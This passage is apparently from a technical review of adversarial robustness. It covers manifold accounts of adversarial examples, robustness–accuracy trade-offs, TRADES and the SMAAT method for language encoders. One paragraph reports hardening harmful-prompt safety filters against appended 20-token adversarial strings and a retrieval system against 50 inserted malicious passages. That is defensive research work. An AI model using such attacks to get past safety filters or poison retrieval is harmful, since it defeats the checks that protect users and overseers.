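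This mixture has almost no effect on clean inputs. An input of length 1 in d dimensions typically has a component of 1/√d along the mixture's direction, or about 0.018 if d is 3,072. An attack of length 0.1 in that direction is more than five times as large, and it affects many neurons at once. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training leaves the network with almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data, weight decay and very long training, while adversarial training removes the mixtures and makes the network robust. This conflicts with the gains from longer training that Haldar and colleagues report, although the two papers make different assumptions about the data.

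The theorem covers only this type of data and network, but Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar pattern in deeper networks. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%, yet most neurons' weight vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more with their earlier values. Some similarity was likely because they started adversarial training from the weights of the normally trained network. The result shows that small changes to existing features can be enough to improve robustness, but it doesn't show that adversarial training from scratch would find the same features.

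*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) supports removal instead, reporting that adversarially trained models systematically drop fragile features. This reduces superposition, the overlap that results when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The paper suggests that models drop these features because each feature an attack can flip raises the adversarial loss, and because fragile features interfere more with the others.

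### Where the accounts agree and differ

For many fragile features, the geometric and feature accounts describe the same change. In the example of birds and insects, the beak is off-manifold in the sense of Haldar and colleagues because it has low variance. The low variance also makes it fragile, since a small perturbation can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues make the connection explicit for data from two Gaussian distributions. In that setting, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distances that matter in the data and the distances that limit the attacker. Adversarial training then produces a classifier based on a combination of the two.

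Dense mixtures are also almost entirely off-manifold. If an input contains k of the d patterns, the nearby inputs with the same patterns form a k-dimensional piece of the data, and only about k/d of a dense mixture's squared length lies in that piece. Unlike the leftover weights in Melamed and colleagues' theorem, which come from the random initialisation, dense mixtures come from training. Allen-Zhu and Li show that adversarial examples therefore transfer between independently trained networks in their setting.

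The relabelled datasets are evidence that leftover weights don't explain all adversarial examples. Those weights differ from one random start to the next, so a new network would learn nothing about the classes from perturbations that exploited only them. The bugs found by Crawford and colleagues fit that explanation better, but they are rare at 8/255. The geometric account is consistent with the relabelled datasets only if off-manifold sensitivity includes learned, predictive information.

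The accounts also make different predictions about ordinary training on altered data. Ilyas and colleagues built a "robustified" dataset by changing unrelated images until their activations in an adversarially trained network matched those of the originals. Ordinary training on this dataset should produce a robust network if fragile features are the whole problem, but should help much less if the problem is unconstrained off-manifold sensitivity. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, this training gave 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, against 3.7% for ordinary training on the original images. At 8/255 it gave only 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training.

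Over 90% of the successful attacks at 8/255 also changed the predictions of networks trained from other random starts, so the failure there is weaker evidence for the geometric prediction than it seems. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had learned fragile features again, because robust features can be built from fragile ones. They used 100-step PGD rather than the stronger AutoAttack, but this matters little because the network already fails under PGD.

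The feature account predicts that clean accuracy will fall whenever training removes a predictive feature, but not when training only removes sensitivity to directions in which the data never vary. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) takes the predicted loss as its premise and restricts the training perturbations so that networks can keep some useful fragile features. *Natural Jammers* (2026) complicates this prediction with evidence that fragile features can also mislead ordinary networks on unaltered photographs.

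## Does it matter whether the training perturbations stay on the manifold?

It matters, at least for images. Training on perturbations that stay on the manifold makes a network more accurate on new images but hardly more robust to ordinary attacks, which mostly leave the manifold. Some researchers use this difference to explain why adversarial training reduces clean accuracy in image classifiers but not in many language models, though the evidence for that explanation is much weaker.

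The two-point example shows why the two kinds of perturbation should have different effects. Adversarial training penalises the leftover second weight that makes w = (1, 3) fragile only if the attack moves the data points off the horizontal axis, and an on-manifold attack can only slide them along it.

### Perturbing the latent code

Stutz and colleagues tested this on images by attacking the latent code, the short list of numbers from which a decoder produces an image:

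1. Find the latent code z of a training image.
2. Search for the change ζ that most raises the classifier's loss on the decoded image, dec(z + ζ), with no coordinate of ζ larger than 0.3.
3. Train the classifier on that decoded image with the original label.

For the FONTS dataset, the decoder is the program that generated the data, so the altered image is still a valid letter. Stutz and colleagues trained five networks at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. On-manifold training reduced the clean error considerably, most of all with few training images.

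Part of this gain comes from the decoder, which contains information about letters that 250 images do not. But training on random changes to the latent code uses the same decoder and was not effective, so the search for the worst change also matters, probably because it finds realistic images that the network still gets wrong.

On-manifold training barely improved ordinary robustness. The success rate of ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3 changed little as the clean error fell, except in networks with ordinary adversarial training. The FONTS manifold is curved, so this result extends the prediction from the two-point example beyond flat data.

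Training on random noise in image space was not effective either, although nearly all of that noise moves images off the manifold. So ordinary robustness seems to require perturbations that leave the manifold and are close to the worst case.

Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data, because on-manifold attacks succeeded less often as the test error fell. On a manifold with many dimensions, however, a model can be accurate on new data and still be vulnerable to on-manifold attacks, as in the sphere experiment of Gilmer and colleagues.

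### When the manifold is only approximate

For real images, Stutz and colleagues had to learn the decoder. They trained a separate generative model for each class, so that changing the latent code of a 5 would produce another 5. The benefit depended on how well these models matched the data:

| Dataset | Source of the on-manifold perturbations | Effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FONTS | The generating program | Large gain, especially with few images |
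| FONTS | One generative model per class | Gain preserved |
| EMNIST | One generative model per class | Smaller but still significant gain |
| Fashion-MNIST | One generative model per class | Gain mostly lost |
| CelebA (faces) | One generative model per class | Gain reduced |
| EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Worst-case shifts, shears, scalings and rotations | Gain recovered |
| FONTS and EMNIST | One generative model for all classes | Slight loss |

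Training on worst-case transformations doesn't require a generative model, because it is enough to know that a rotated shirt is still a shirt. It also helped more than training on random transformations of the same kind.

The loss in the last row has a different cause. When all classes share one latent space, a small change to the code can turn a 5 into a 6, but the training label stays 5. Stutz and colleagues reduced the limit on the change from 0.3 to 0.1, but some images still crossed the class boundary. On-manifold training therefore requires knowing the class boundaries as well as the manifold, and the classifier is supposed to learn those boundaries from training.

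### Combining both kinds of perturbation

Ordinary adversarial training may leave a network vulnerable to attacks along the manifold. Stutz and colleagues point out that once a network fits its data well, the loss is close to zero all along the manifold. The loss gradient is then almost perpendicular to the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the manifold. Xiao and colleagues prove for a synthetic data model that adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions and neglects attacks along the manifold. Consistent with this, their on-manifold attacks on real images often succeed.

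When Stutz and colleagues trained on both on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations, clean accuracy was higher but robustness was lower than with ordinary adversarial training.

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) had more success in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*. They avoided the approximation problem by projecting ImageNet photographs onto the manifold of an image generator and using the projections as their dataset. Training on latent perturbations alone improved clean accuracy and robustness to on-manifold attacks, but ordinary attacks still succeeded. This matches the result on FONTS, whose images are much simpler.

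Dual manifold adversarial training adds the loss under a latent-space attack to the loss under an image-space attack. It was about as robust to ordinary attacks as standard adversarial training and improved performance on normal images. It also gave more protection against changes absent from training, such as colour shifts and image filters.

### Splitting the adversarial risk

If the two kinds of perturbation have separate effects, it would be convenient to defend against each separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, prove that this is almost enough. Let adversarial risk, R_adv(ε), be the share of the data that an attack of ℓ2 length up to ε can get misclassified. For ε below a limit that depends on the shape of the manifold,

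R_adv(ε) ≤ R_std + R_nor(ε) + R_in(2ε) + NNR(ε)

- **R_std**, the standard risk, is the ordinary error rate.
- **R_nor(ε)**, the normal risk, is the share of points that a perturbation at right angles to the manifold can get misclassified.
- **R_in(2ε)**, the in-manifold risk, is the share for which there is a misclassified point on the manifold within 2ε.
- **NNR(ε)**, the nearby-normal risk, is the share of points that are safe from both of these attacks but have a neighbour within 2ε along the manifold that is vulnerable to a perpendicular one.

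In the proof, the factor of 2 comes from the triangle inequality. Suppose an attack moves a data point x to a misclassified point x′ at most ε away. Let x″ be the point on the manifold closest to x′. Because x is itself on the manifold, x″ is also at most ε from x′, so it is at most 2ε from x. If the classifier gets x″ wrong, x counts towards the in-manifold risk. If it gets x″ right, the step from x″ to x′ is a successful perpendicular attack on a neighbour of x.

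When the normal risk is exactly zero, the last term also disappears. A continuous classifier cannot have an isolated vulnerable point, because the points around it would be vulnerable too and would add up to a positive risk. Zhang and colleagues construct a counterexample showing that a very small normal risk is not always nearly as good.

The data lie on a line segment of length 1 in the plane, and every point has the same label. The classifier is correct up to a distance of 1 above and below the segment, except in n narrow slots, where it is correct only up to a distance of ε/2, so the boundary looks like a comb. Each slot is 1/n² wide, so together the slots cover 1/n of the segment.

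For example, take ε = 0.1 and n = 20:

- The classifier labels the whole line correctly, so the standard risk and the in-manifold risk are both zero.
- A perpendicular attack succeeds only in the slots. There are 20 of them, each 0.0025 wide, so the normal risk is 5%.
- A diagonal attack can move sideways to a slot and then up. It has to rise by just over 0.05, which leaves room for a sideways move of up to (√3/2)ε, or about 0.087. No point on the line is more than 0.046 from a slot, so the attack succeeds everywhere and the adversarial risk is 100%.

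The nearby-normal risk accounts for the remaining 95%. With a thousand slots, the normal risk falls to 0.1%, but the adversarial risk is still 100%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a defence could concentrate on the normal risk, which might avoid the conflict with clean accuracy. But such a defence could accept a classifier like the comb. Training against perpendicular attacks alone would count it as 95% robust, while ordinary adversarial training would count every point as an error. A real network is unlikely to learn slots forty times narrower than the perturbation budget, and a penalty on gradients or curvature would discourage them. Still, a low *average* sensitivity to off-manifold noise, such as Srinivas and colleagues measured, does not by itself guarantee robustness.

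### Images and text

Words are discrete, so adversarial training for language models often perturbs embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. Its effects differ from those in vision. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025) compares vision models with encoders such as BERT, which convert text into vectors that a classifier can use, and decoders such as LLaMA-2, which generate text. Vision models become more robust but lose clean accuracy. Encoders lose very little clean accuracy, but their robustness also improves less.

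An earlier version, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024), illustrates the difference with figures. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raises robust accuracy by about 40 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 8. For an encoder on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, it raises robust accuracy by about 10 points and clean accuracy by about 1.

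Altinisik and colleagues attribute the difference to the intrinsic dimension of the data at the layer where training applies the perturbation. If the data vary in few directions compared with the size of the layer, most perturbations leave the manifold, and training should increase robustness but reduce clean accuracy. More perturbations stay on the manifold when the data vary in many directions, which should improve clean accuracy.

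The 2024 version tests this with two measurements at each layer. The first is the intrinsic dimension, estimated by the two-nearest-neighbour method and divided by the size of the layer. The second is the distance of adversarial examples from the subspace spanned by the leading principal components of the training data.

| Models | Relative intrinsic dimension in deeper layers | Distance of adversarial examples from the flat space in deeper layers |
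|---|---|---|
| Encoders: BERT and RoBERTa | Falls | Rises |
| Vision: ViT, DeiT and VGG-13 | Rises | Mostly falls |
| Decoders: LLaMA-2, Vicuna and Mistral | Rises | Mostly falls |

This is the predicted pattern. Vision models and decoders have the lowest relative dimension near the input, while encoders have it near the output.

### SMAAT

Altinisik and colleagues used these measurements to choose where to attack during training. Their method, Scalable Manifold Aware Adversarial Training (SMAAT), estimates the intrinsic dimension of each layer, selects the layer where it is lowest, and runs PGD on the vectors at that layer instead of at the input. For vision models and decoders, the method selects the first layer, so SMAAT is the same as standard adversarial training. For BERT and RoBERTa, it selects the last layer. Only the part of the model after the perturbation continues to train.

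The robust accuracies below are averages over three attacks that replace words in the text. FreeLB++ is a method that perturbs the first layer.

| BERT | Clean accuracy: standard | FreeLB++ | SMAAT | Robust accuracy: standard | FreeLB++ | SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.5% | 95.1% | 94.6% | 34.2% | 47.1% | 73.5% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.2% | 93.2% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 32.6% | 67.4% |
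| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.0% | 95.6% | 97.0% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 75.9% |

Altinisik and colleagues also applied SMAAT to safety filters, small classifiers that detect harmful prompts. The attack appended a tailored string of 20 tokens to each prompt. On one dataset, SMAAT raised a RoBERTa filter's detection rate under attack from 0.3% to 96.8%, but a BERT filter reached only 51.6% with SMAAT, little better than the 48.5% with FreeLB++. In a document-retrieval system where an attacker had inserted 50 malicious passages, SMAAT raised the share of queries with no malicious passage in the top ten results from 26.1% to 85.7%.

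SMAAT also needs less computation, because each attack step passes through only the end of the network. The two versions of the paper differ on how much less. The 2025 abstract gives a 25–33% reduction in GPU time, while the 2024 version reports that SMAAT needs only 25–33% of the time. The 2024 figure is consistent with that version's statement that SMAAT trained about three times as fast as standard adversarial training.

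SMAAT's robustness gains may be overstated. Word-replacement attacks usually choose which words to change based on the model's confidence, so an extremely confident classifier can make them fail, much as masked gradients make PGD fail. A fixed set of adversarial texts avoids this problem. On one such set, AdvGLUE, SMAAT raised BERT's accuracy from 39.5% to 45.1% and RoBERTa's from 27.5% to 39.6%. These gains of 6 and 12 points are much smaller than the 39 to 69 points in the word-replacement tests, although the tasks also differ. A more direct check would be to run the attacks on the undefended model and test the SMAAT model on the resulting texts.

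### Does intrinsic dimension explain the difference?

The best evidence for the explanation comes from varying which layer is perturbed. When Altinisik and colleagues trained BERT on Yelp with perturbations at successively deeper layers, robustness to a word-replacement attack rose steadily. Perturbing only the last layer of a vision transformer or of LLaMA-2 gave no more robustness than standard training. Altinisik and colleagues also report in their 2025 conference slides that, across layers of LLaMA-2, BERT and VGG, lower dimension was associated with better robustness and higher dimension with better clean accuracy. But moving the attack to another layer also changes how much of the network the perturbation passes through and what a given perturbation size means.

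The measurements of adversarial examples are harder to interpret, because each kind of model was tested with a different attack. The attacks on encoders replaced words, but had to use real words and roughly preserve the meaning of the text. The attacks on vision models used PGD, which can change every pixel independently. The attacks on decoders added an optimised string to the end of harmful prompts, and the comparison data came from an unrelated set of prompts about helpfulness. Word replacements would probably stay closest to the manifold whatever the model's intrinsic dimension. They also differ from the perturbations that FreeLB++ and SMAAT use in training, which shift the vectors directly.

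Another problem with the BERT measurements is that they use the vector of a single summary token, which the model adds to every text. This token starts from the same value in every text and collects information layer by layer, so a changed word can only affect it gradually. The distance of adversarial examples from the manifold could therefore rise with depth even if the manifold had the same shape throughout. Altinisik and colleagues use this delay to explain why the distance in some vision models and decoders peaks shortly after the first layer, but it applies to BERT as well. The delay can't fully explain the rise in BERT, because the vision transformers use the same kind of token and show the opposite trend in later layers.

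Principal components also describe a curved manifold poorly. A circle is one-dimensional, but its points vary in two directions, so its principal components span the whole plane. By this measure, a step straight out from the circle counts as on-manifold. The estimates for CIFAR-10 suggest that the space spanned by the principal components can have several times as many dimensions as the manifold.

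The results for clean accuracy fit the explanation least well. If off-manifold perturbations reduce clean accuracy, SMAAT should reduce it, since it targets the layer where most perturbations leave the manifold. Yet clean accuracy stayed within 0.5 points of standard training on all three datasets for both BERT and RoBERTa. It also stayed about the same with perturbations at deeper layers of BERT. Freezing the earlier layers may protect clean accuracy, but then the effect would come from the training procedure, not the manifold.

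The clean-accuracy gains from perturbing the first layer are small, too. FreeLB++ improved on standard training by 0.3 to 1.0 points in four of the six comparisons and was 0.9 to 1.4 points worse in the other two, both on Yelp. Each test used 1,000 texts, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 points.

Other methods give better evidence that adversarial training can improve language models on ordinary inputs. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* reports an increase from 93.0 to 94.9 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) found that replacing words with synonyms during training can improve standard accuracy or accuracy on texts from a different source. Replacing a word with a synonym usually produces another plausible text, so this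 gain resembles the one from on-manifold training on images. But the gain doesn't depend on any layer's dimension, because the method changes the words themselves.

Theory supports the robustness part of the explanation. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves that a larger gap between the dimensions of the data and the input space makes normally trained two-layer ReLU networks more vulnerable to off-manifold attacks. The gap does not affect their accuracy on data from the observed space. The theorem does not cover adversarially trained networks, so it leaves open whether training on off-manifold perturbations reduces clean accuracy.

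Images and text also differ in ways unrelated to dimension. BERT and RoBERTa learn from a large amount of text before they learn to classify reviews, whereas most CIFAR-10 networks start from random weights. The language tasks have two to four classes, while CIFAR-10 has ten, and there is no clear way to compare a distance between embeddings with a budget of 8/255 per pixel. An experiment could avoid these differences by using only images and enlarging them by interpolation, as Bordt and colleagues did. If Altinisik and colleagues are right, adversarial training should reduce clean accuracy more on the enlarged images, provided that the perturbation budget grows in proportion to the distances between images.

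## Why does adversarial training lower clean accuracy?

Adversarial training at the usual budgets probably lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers for two reasons. It makes networks ignore small signals that help on unaltered images, and learning to be robust takes more data than learning to be accurate. Some theorems show that for certain data, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. They assume that the attack can move an input into a region occupied by another class, which the usual budgets rarely allow in the standard image datasets. Most of the proposed causes would apply even if the data did not lie near a manifold.

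*VanillaBench* (2026) finds that recent robust models come closer to ordinary models in clean accuracy than earlier ones did, but that the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

### Useful but fragile signals

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two coordinates. Coordinate 1 equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. Coordinate 2 is always 0.1y. Only four inputs are possible:

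| Input | Label | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | +1 | 45% |
| (−1, 0.1) | +1 | 5% |
| (−1, −0.1) | −1 | 45% |
| (1, −0.1) | −1 | 5% |

A classifier that uses only the sign of coordinate 2 has 100% clean accuracy. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.5 can always flip that sign, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that uses only the sign of coordinate 1 is right 90% of the time, with or without the attack.

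No classifier can exceed 90% accuracy under this attack. The inputs (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have opposite labels but are only 0.2 apart, so the attacker can turn either into the other. A classifier can be robust at only one of them, and its robust accuracy is higher if that is the common one, (1, 0.1). The classifier must then output +1 everywhere within 0.5 of that input, including at (1, −0.1), so it gets the rare input wrong even without an attack. The same applies to the two inputs on the left. Any classifier with 90% robust accuracy therefore has exactly 90% clean accuracy.

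One compromise is a classifier that answers +1 when coordinate 1 is positive and otherwise goes by coordinate 2. It has 95% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy. If the budget is below 0.1, clean and robust accuracy no longer conflict, because coordinate 2 alone is enough for 100% robust accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues proved a similar result with many noisy signals in place of coordinate 2. One strong feature equals the label y with probability p, and each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. With d = 900 and η = 0.1, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 900 matches it 99.9% of the time. An attack that shifts every weak feature by 2η, or 0.2, toward the other class gives these features the other class's distribution.

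Their theorem covers every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the ℓ∞ budget is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

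The factor arises because some attacked inputs look the same as clean inputs of the other class. Suppose an input of class +1 has a correct strong feature. After the attack, its strong feature still points to +1, but its weak features point to −1. A clean input of class −1 with a wrong strong feature has the same pattern. Such attacked inputs make up 95% of class +1, while such clean inputs make up only 5% of class −1. Answering +1 to inputs with this pattern therefore gains robust accuracy on class +1 and loses clean accuracy on class −1, at a ratio of 95 to 5. The same rule applies to the two-coordinate example with a factor of 9, so 5% clean error allowed 45% robust accuracy.

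More data cannot help in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, because the best possible classifier is fragile. This doesn't contradict the √ε and ε bounds of Morris and colleagues, which describe what happens as the budget shrinks for a fixed data distribution, whereas the budget in this construction is always larger than the weak signals.

Real images contain weak signals of this kind. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gives weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while a robust one gives no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. They also got a robust classifier without adversarial training, by using ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels. As they added more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. For CIFAR-10, the relabelled datasets of Ilyas and colleagues are the main evidence that fragile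 features help to classify new images.

### Which directions cost accuracy

Making a classifier insensitive in some direction reduces clean accuracy only if that direction helps to predict the label. Tanner and colleagues make this precise for linear classifiers when a fixed vector of true weights determines the labels. If the labels contain no noise, the clean error is the angle between the learned and true weights divided by 180 degrees, where the angle is measured after scaling each direction by how much the data vary along it. An angle of 18 degrees, for example, gives a clean error of 10%.

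Adversarial training shrinks the learned weights in the directions it defends. This lowers clean accuracy when the true weights in those directions are not zero, because the shrinking turns the learned weights away from the true ones. If the true weights there are zero, the shrinking removes only error, so the angle between the learned and true weights does not grow.

Tanner and colleagues studied how the choice of directions matters, using data with two blocks of equally useful features, one robust and one fragile. They varied how strongly training protected each block. With plentiful data, protecting the fragile block more raised the clean error and reduced the share of correctly classified points that an attack could flip. The total error under attack could rise or fall. Protecting all features equally worked well, because a uniform attack already does most of its damage to the fragile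 ones.

The same kind of loss of clean accuracy occurs in linear transformers, a simplified version of the network design behind language models. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in all but the simplest case of its data model, any positive training budget raises the clean error by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data. This is again because the best robust weights point in a different direction from the best clean weights.

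### TRADES and the price of robustness

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the conflict into a setting that the user can adjust. They start from the split that Bungert and colleagues later expressed as a perimeter: the robust error is the natural error (mistakes on clean inputs) plus the boundary error (correct answers that an attack can overturn). Their training method, TRADES, minimises the average of

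L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term compares the network's output on the clean image with the label. The second compares the network's outputs on the clean and altered images, so it needs no label and penalises any change in the output, whether or not the clean output is correct. Standard adversarial training has only one term, which compares the output on the altered image with the label, so it cannot weight the two errors separately.

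A larger 1/λ puts more weight on robustness. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the results were:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As robustness increases, each further point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 raises robust accuracy by 11.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8, while going from 1 to 5 raises robust accuracy by only 6.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3. On MNIST, going from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

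The split doesn't explain why robustness would lower clean accuracy, since a classifier might have low error of both kinds. Zhang and colleagues give an example where this is impossible. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into intervals of width ε with alternating labels. The Bayes classifier makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier has a lower robust error. As in the two-coordinate example, the classes are so close together that the attack can move an input from one to the other.

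### Classifiers that are too simple

A classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist but be more complicated than the classifiers searched during training. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) notes that people seem to classify images both accurately and robustly, then constructs tasks where only simple classifiers face a trade-off between the two.

In one of them, each of n coordinates equals the label with probability 0.51 and its negative with probability 0.49. Adding up the coordinates gives a very accurate linear classifier. With n = 22,500, the sum averages 450 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 150. An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.5 can shift the sum by 11,250, which is easily enough to reverse its sign. But if the classifier first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1, the attack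 has no effect.

No linear classifier can do what the rounding does. A classifier that uses a single coordinate is robust but only 51% accurate. For classifiers that add up any chosen set of coordinates, Nakkiran proves that

adversarial error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

where γ is a positive constant that depends on the budget. With k coordinates in the sum, the clean error cannot be lower than 0.49^k, and robust accuracy shrinks exponentially as k grows. The more coordinates a classifier uses to become accurate, the less robust it is.

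Rounding is an easy fix, so Nakkiran also constructs a task with no easy fix. The input contains random bits, and the label is a function of those bits that takes exponential time to compute. One extra coordinate also encodes the label, but its signal is so small that an attack can erase it. An ordinary classifier can read the label from that coordinate, while a robust classifier has to compute the function.

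It is unclear how much of the loss of clean accuracy in deep networks this explains. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that such networks are flexible enough to fit even randomly labelled images. This objection does not rule out a possibility Nakkiran allows for, that gradient descent in practice finds much simpler networks than it could in principle reach.

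### Are the classes far enough apart?

The conflict in the two-coordinate example disappears if the classes are more than twice the budget apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this holds for real images. For each image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measured in ℓ∞:

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual budget |
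|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

All of these distances are more than twice the budget. For CIFAR-10, the classes would stay separate up to a budget of about 0.106, or 27/255. Yang and colleagues first had to remove a few bad examples from two of the datasets, such as identical images with different labels. In SVHN, they removed three of 73,257 images.

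They then proved that separation makes a perfect robust classifier possible. Suppose that any two classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, let f_i(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible member of that class, divided by r, and choose the class with the smallest value. At a real image, the value for the correct class is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving the image by up to r changes each value by at most 1, so the value for the correct class is still at most 1 and no other value is below 1.

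Separation guarantees that this classifier exists, but constructing it requires knowing every image that could belong to each class. With only a training set, the natural substitute is to use the label of the nearest training image, which can be wrong even when the classes are separated. For example, a test image of a cat may be 0.22 away from the nearest training image of a dog and even further from the nearest one of a cat.

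Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separated samples do not prove that the underlying classes are separated. They argue that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues assumes overlapping classes and a perturbation budget large enough to reverse the weak features, whereas standard image datasets have clear gaps between classes and the budgets used with them are small. This counters the claim that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable, but leaves open whether networks trained in practice depend on fragile signals. Tsipras and colleagues had already suggested that networks might, even where a perfect robust classifier exists.

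The training results show where the accuracy goes. These figures are for CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD:

| Training method | Clean accuracy: training images | Test images | Robust accuracy: training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 93.81% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |
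| Gradient penalty | 94.90% | 80.74% | 25.26% | 21.32% |

The adversarially trained network classifies almost all of its training images correctly, and most of them robustly. It lost clean accuracy on new images, so the problem is mainly generalisation. The gradient penalty, by contrast, already lowered accuracy on the training images. On Restricted ImageNet, about half of adversarial training's three-point loss was already present on the training images.

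Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to improve generalisation, recovered some of the lost clean accuracy. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of one TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and adding dropout to standard adversarial training there raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but did not improve robustness.

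A flexible network can also reach high training accuracy without fragile signals by memorising its training images, but it can then lack the information those signals would have provided about new images.

### Correct labels can still raise the error

Adversarial training adds altered copies of images, whose labels are assumed to be correct. Raghunathan and colleagues show that with limited data, these copies can lower clean accuracy even if the labels are correct and a perfect linear model exists with no conflict between accuracy and robustness.

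Their example has three weights and one training point, (0, 0, 1). Many weight vectors fit this point, and training picks the shortest, which sets the first two weights to zero. The true values of those weights are 1 and 0. When a second point, (1, 1, 0), is added with its correct label of 1, the shortest solution sets both weights to 0.5. The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 0.5. The average squared error on new data rises if the variance along the second coordinate is more than three times the variance along the first. With variances of 1 and 10, for example, it rises from 1 to 2.75.

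The added point in that example has its own label, but the same thing can happen with an altered copy that keeps the original label. Suppose the true label is the first coordinate. One training point is (1, 1, 0), with label 1, and its altered copy is (1, 2, 1), also correctly labelled 1. The shortest weight vector that fits the original is (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the shortest that fits both is (2/3, 1/3, −1/3). The first two weights are now closer to their true values, but the third, which was correct, is now wrong. If the data have variances of 1, 1 and 10 along the three coordinates, the average squared error rises from 0.5 to 1.33.

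Raghunathan and colleagues show that the extra data cannot raise the clean error if the data vary equally in all directions, or if the original and added points together determine every weight. Because of the second condition, this cause should matter less as the training set grows. On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank with more labelled images.

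Tsipras and colleagues had reported a seemingly opposite result, in which adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. Theoretical work by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues cite, may reconcile the two results. It found that for small budgets, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks.

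Robust self-training reduces the loss of clean accuracy. An ordinary network first labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second network then trains robustly on those images and the original ones. For linear regression with noiseless labels and unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this method never increases the clean error. With 500,000 unlabelled images, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached a clean accuracy of 91.8% and a robust accuracy of 58.5%, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for standard adversarial training. Ordinary training reached a clean accuracy of 95.2%, so robust self-training closed a little over half of the gap between standard adversarial training and ordinary training.

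### Budgets that cover real changes of class

Adversarial training assumes that no alteration within the budget changes the true class. If the budget is too large, the network learns to ignore differences that do change it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this excess invariance on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* by finding small alterations that change the digit people see but not the network's prediction.

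They took a test digit, searched for the closest training digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and moved the test digit towards it as far as the budget allowed. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class:

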